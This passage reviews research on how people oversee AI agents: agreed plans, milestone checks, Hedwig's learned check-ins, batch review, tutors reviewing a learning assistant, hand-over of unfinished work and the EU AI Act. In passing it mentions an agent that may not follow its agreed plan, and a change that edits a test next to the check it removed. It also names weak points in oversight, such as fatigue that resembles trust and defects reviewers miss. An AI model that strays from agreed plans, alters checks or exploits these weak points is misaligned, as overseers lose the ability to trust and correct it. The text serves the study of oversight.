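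Some designers hope that planning will reduce the need to watch. *Magentic-UI* (2025), which describes an agent that plans together with its user, suggests that people who have agreed on a plan can monitor its execution less closely. That would save attention, but the overseer would be relying on a plan that the agent may not have followed.

Other studies suggest that planning changes how people work with AI. In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026), 24 people used a spreadsheet agent with and without a plan mode. Planning affected how they exchanged information with the agent and improved their view of the collaboration.

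People can also learn by changing a plan and running it again. In *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025), participants edited messages 24 times over eight sessions with teams of agents. Some edits made instructions more specific or simplified the task, while others changed the plan to see what the agents would do differently. Such experiments might improve a user's mental model in ways reading a plan can't, but they are safe only where the agents can't damage anything.

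### Checking in at milestones

An agent can also stop during the job. In the database move, it might stop after copying 100 test orders and again before switching the shop to the new database. At each stop, the developer compares the current state with what they expected. If something is wrong, they find the first faulty step and tell the agent to redo the work from there.

*When Should Users Check?* (2025) presents a way to choose these milestones. Each check takes time, but a late check can mean redoing more work. Suppose an agent makes an error in the second of 12 ten-second steps. If the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo 11 steps, taking 110 seconds. If the user checks after the fourth step, the agent has to redo only three, taking 30 seconds.

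The error could occur at any step, so the researchers' program weighs each possibility by its probability. If the agent gets each step right with probability p, the chance that it makes its first error at step m is

pᵐ⁻¹(1 − p)

For each possible milestone, the program adds the time the check takes to the expected time for finding errors, redoing work and finishing the job. It works backwards from the last step to find the set of milestones with the lowest total time.

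Forty-eight people tried milestone checks with a simulated agent that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. Jobs took an average of 229 seconds with milestone checks, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds with a single check at the end. Milestone checks shortened jobs by about 29% when the error came early but lengthened them by 4.5% when it came late. 81% of participants preferred having milestones.

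The experiment measured time, not awareness, and six of each participant's seven trials contained an error. The program also assumed that the agent got between 87.5% and 93% of steps right, so it would complete only about a third of jobs without a mistake. If an agent got 99.9% of steps right, it would complete 12 steps without error about 99% of the time, and the program would recommend very few checks. The researchers suggest that occasional checks of a reliable agent could keep people from becoming complacent, but they didn't test this.

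People can also miss the error even when there is a milestone. In an earlier part of the research, eight people reviewed real agents' work. In three trials of the cooking game, participants noticed an unexpected result but overlooked the first mistake because they assumed the agent would correct itself later.

### Letting the agent learn when to ask

Developers differ in how often they want an agent to check in with them. For *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents, 20 of whom had programmed for at least eight years. Eleven wanted check-ins at key milestones, and two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened. Thirteen worried about subtle bugs getting through review, and 12 about losing their own understanding of the code.

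Hedwig is a coding agent that learns when to check in with developers. They can set fixed rules, such as never editing the settings of the live system. For other actions, a statistical model calculates a score from 13 features, including the size of the change, how much it could affect and whether the developer has approved similar changes. Hedwig carries out actions with high or middling scores, listing the middling ones in a summary, and asks the developer about those with low scores. The answers then update the model.

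Shukla and colleagues evaluated Hedwig without any users. They trained it on invented decisions by a cautious and a permissive developer, then gave it two small programming tasks involving 11 changes. Another AI model judged that the cautious developer would want to review four of the changes and the permissive developer none. For the cautious developer, Hedwig asked about all four and two others, while Claude Code, with written instructions to be cautious, asked about only two of the four. For the permissive developer, Hedwig asked four times and Claude Code didn't ask at all. The researchers ran each condition only once, so the results illustrate how Hedwig works but don't show how well it would work for real developers.

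Learning from approvals is risky because a developer who approves several changes without reading them looks much like one who has good reason to trust the agent. As a result, Hedwig may ask less often just when the developer has stopped paying attention. Hedwig also records how carefully developers review changes, which might help to distinguish trust from fatigue, but a study with real users would have to test this.

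### Reviewing finished work in batches

In a batch review, the agent completes one unit of work, shows all the changes together and waits before starting the next. Related changes are easier to judge this way. A developer who sees an edited test next to the check it removed is more likely to notice the problem than one who approved each step separately. But in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people missed most of the silent defects even when they could see the finished code. That experiment didn't compare batches with step-by-step approval.

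Reviewing one batch after another can also be dull. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. Their job included reviewing at least five conversations a week between students and an AI learning assistant, and writing feedback on how the assistant should have behaved. The researchers attended 12 weekly meetings, ran two workshops and gave the tutors four questionnaires.

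The tutors found the reviews repetitive and didn't know whether their feedback changed anything. In week nine, the researchers made six changes:

- a filter for choosing which conversations to review;
- a page for sharing conversations with other tutors;
- a way to save conversations for later;
- an inbox with comments on the tutors' feedback;
- a way to send messages to students;
- new instructions for the assistant, based on the tutors' earlier feedback.

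Tutors most valued the filter, which let them focus on interesting conversations, and the sharing page, which gave them a sense of community. But they doubted that their reviews mattered, because the assistant had changed only once in response.

Faas and colleagues studied how the tutors experienced the work but did not measure how many errors they found. The filter could make oversight worse if tutors skip ordinary conversations that contain mistakes. An employer could reduce this risk by letting overseers choose some of their cases and assigning the rest at random.

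The tutors also lacked a clear standard. One noticed that they had treated something as a problem in one chat but not in another. Better displays can reveal such inconsistencies, but nobody can measure how many errors the overseers miss until someone decides how the assistant should behave.

### Doing the work without the agent

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying work without AI, or alternate between doing it with and without AI. A developer might fix one fault a week by hand and then compare the solution with the agent's. The paper doesn't test this with people who oversee agents, so support for the idea comes largely from fields such as aviation.

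Pilots in the research had kept their hand-flying skills better than their ability to work out what was happening, which suggests choosing practice tasks carefully. For a developer, finding out why half the orders failed to copy is probably better practice than writing routine code.

Overseers can also practise judging an agent's work, and the tasks in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) could serve as exercises. Participants improve an agent's plan without AI, then read an agent's output, critique it and suggest changes for the next attempt.

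### Can people take over an agent's unfinished work?

No published experiment appears to measure how well people complete an unfinished job they take over from an AI agent. This is a serious gap because an overseer may need to take over when an agent gets stuck or has to be stopped.

Researchers have studied agents taking over work from other agents. *Handoff Debt* (2026) tests coding agents on tasks that another agent left unfinished, and measures whether they succeed and how much text and how many steps they need. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and Li, 2026) tests six AI models on 1,039 tasks. Structured notes about the earlier work helped every model recover relevant information about the code and helped most models continue the work. The models that were best at recovering information were not the best at continuing, so the two abilities need separate tests.

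People might benefit from such notes too, but they can't read a long log in seconds as an AI model can. An experiment could stop an agent halfway through moving a database of orders and ask developers to finish the job. Some would have agreed on the plan beforehand, some would have checked in at milestones, and others would have done neither. The experiment would compare what they knew when they took over, how long they took and how many orders they lost. This would show whether these activities prepare people for a takeover or only make them feel prepared.

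### What does European law require?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively and reduce risks that technical safeguards can't remove. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise the requirements, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output, and disregard, override or reverse it. They must also be able to intervene and to stay alert to the danger of relying too much on the system.

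The law doesn't cover every AI agent. An agent that moves a web shop's order records would probably not count as high-risk, but Faas and colleagues note that AI involved in grading or assessing students may count. The Act's rules for most high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing that date, so organisations should check the current timetable.

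A provider can show that a system has a stop button much more easily than it can show that the overseer would notice when to press it. Mitchell and colleagues point out that oversight rules barely address whether people can realistically do what the rules require at each decision. To find out, an organisation would have to test its overseers on the real job, for example with planted errors.
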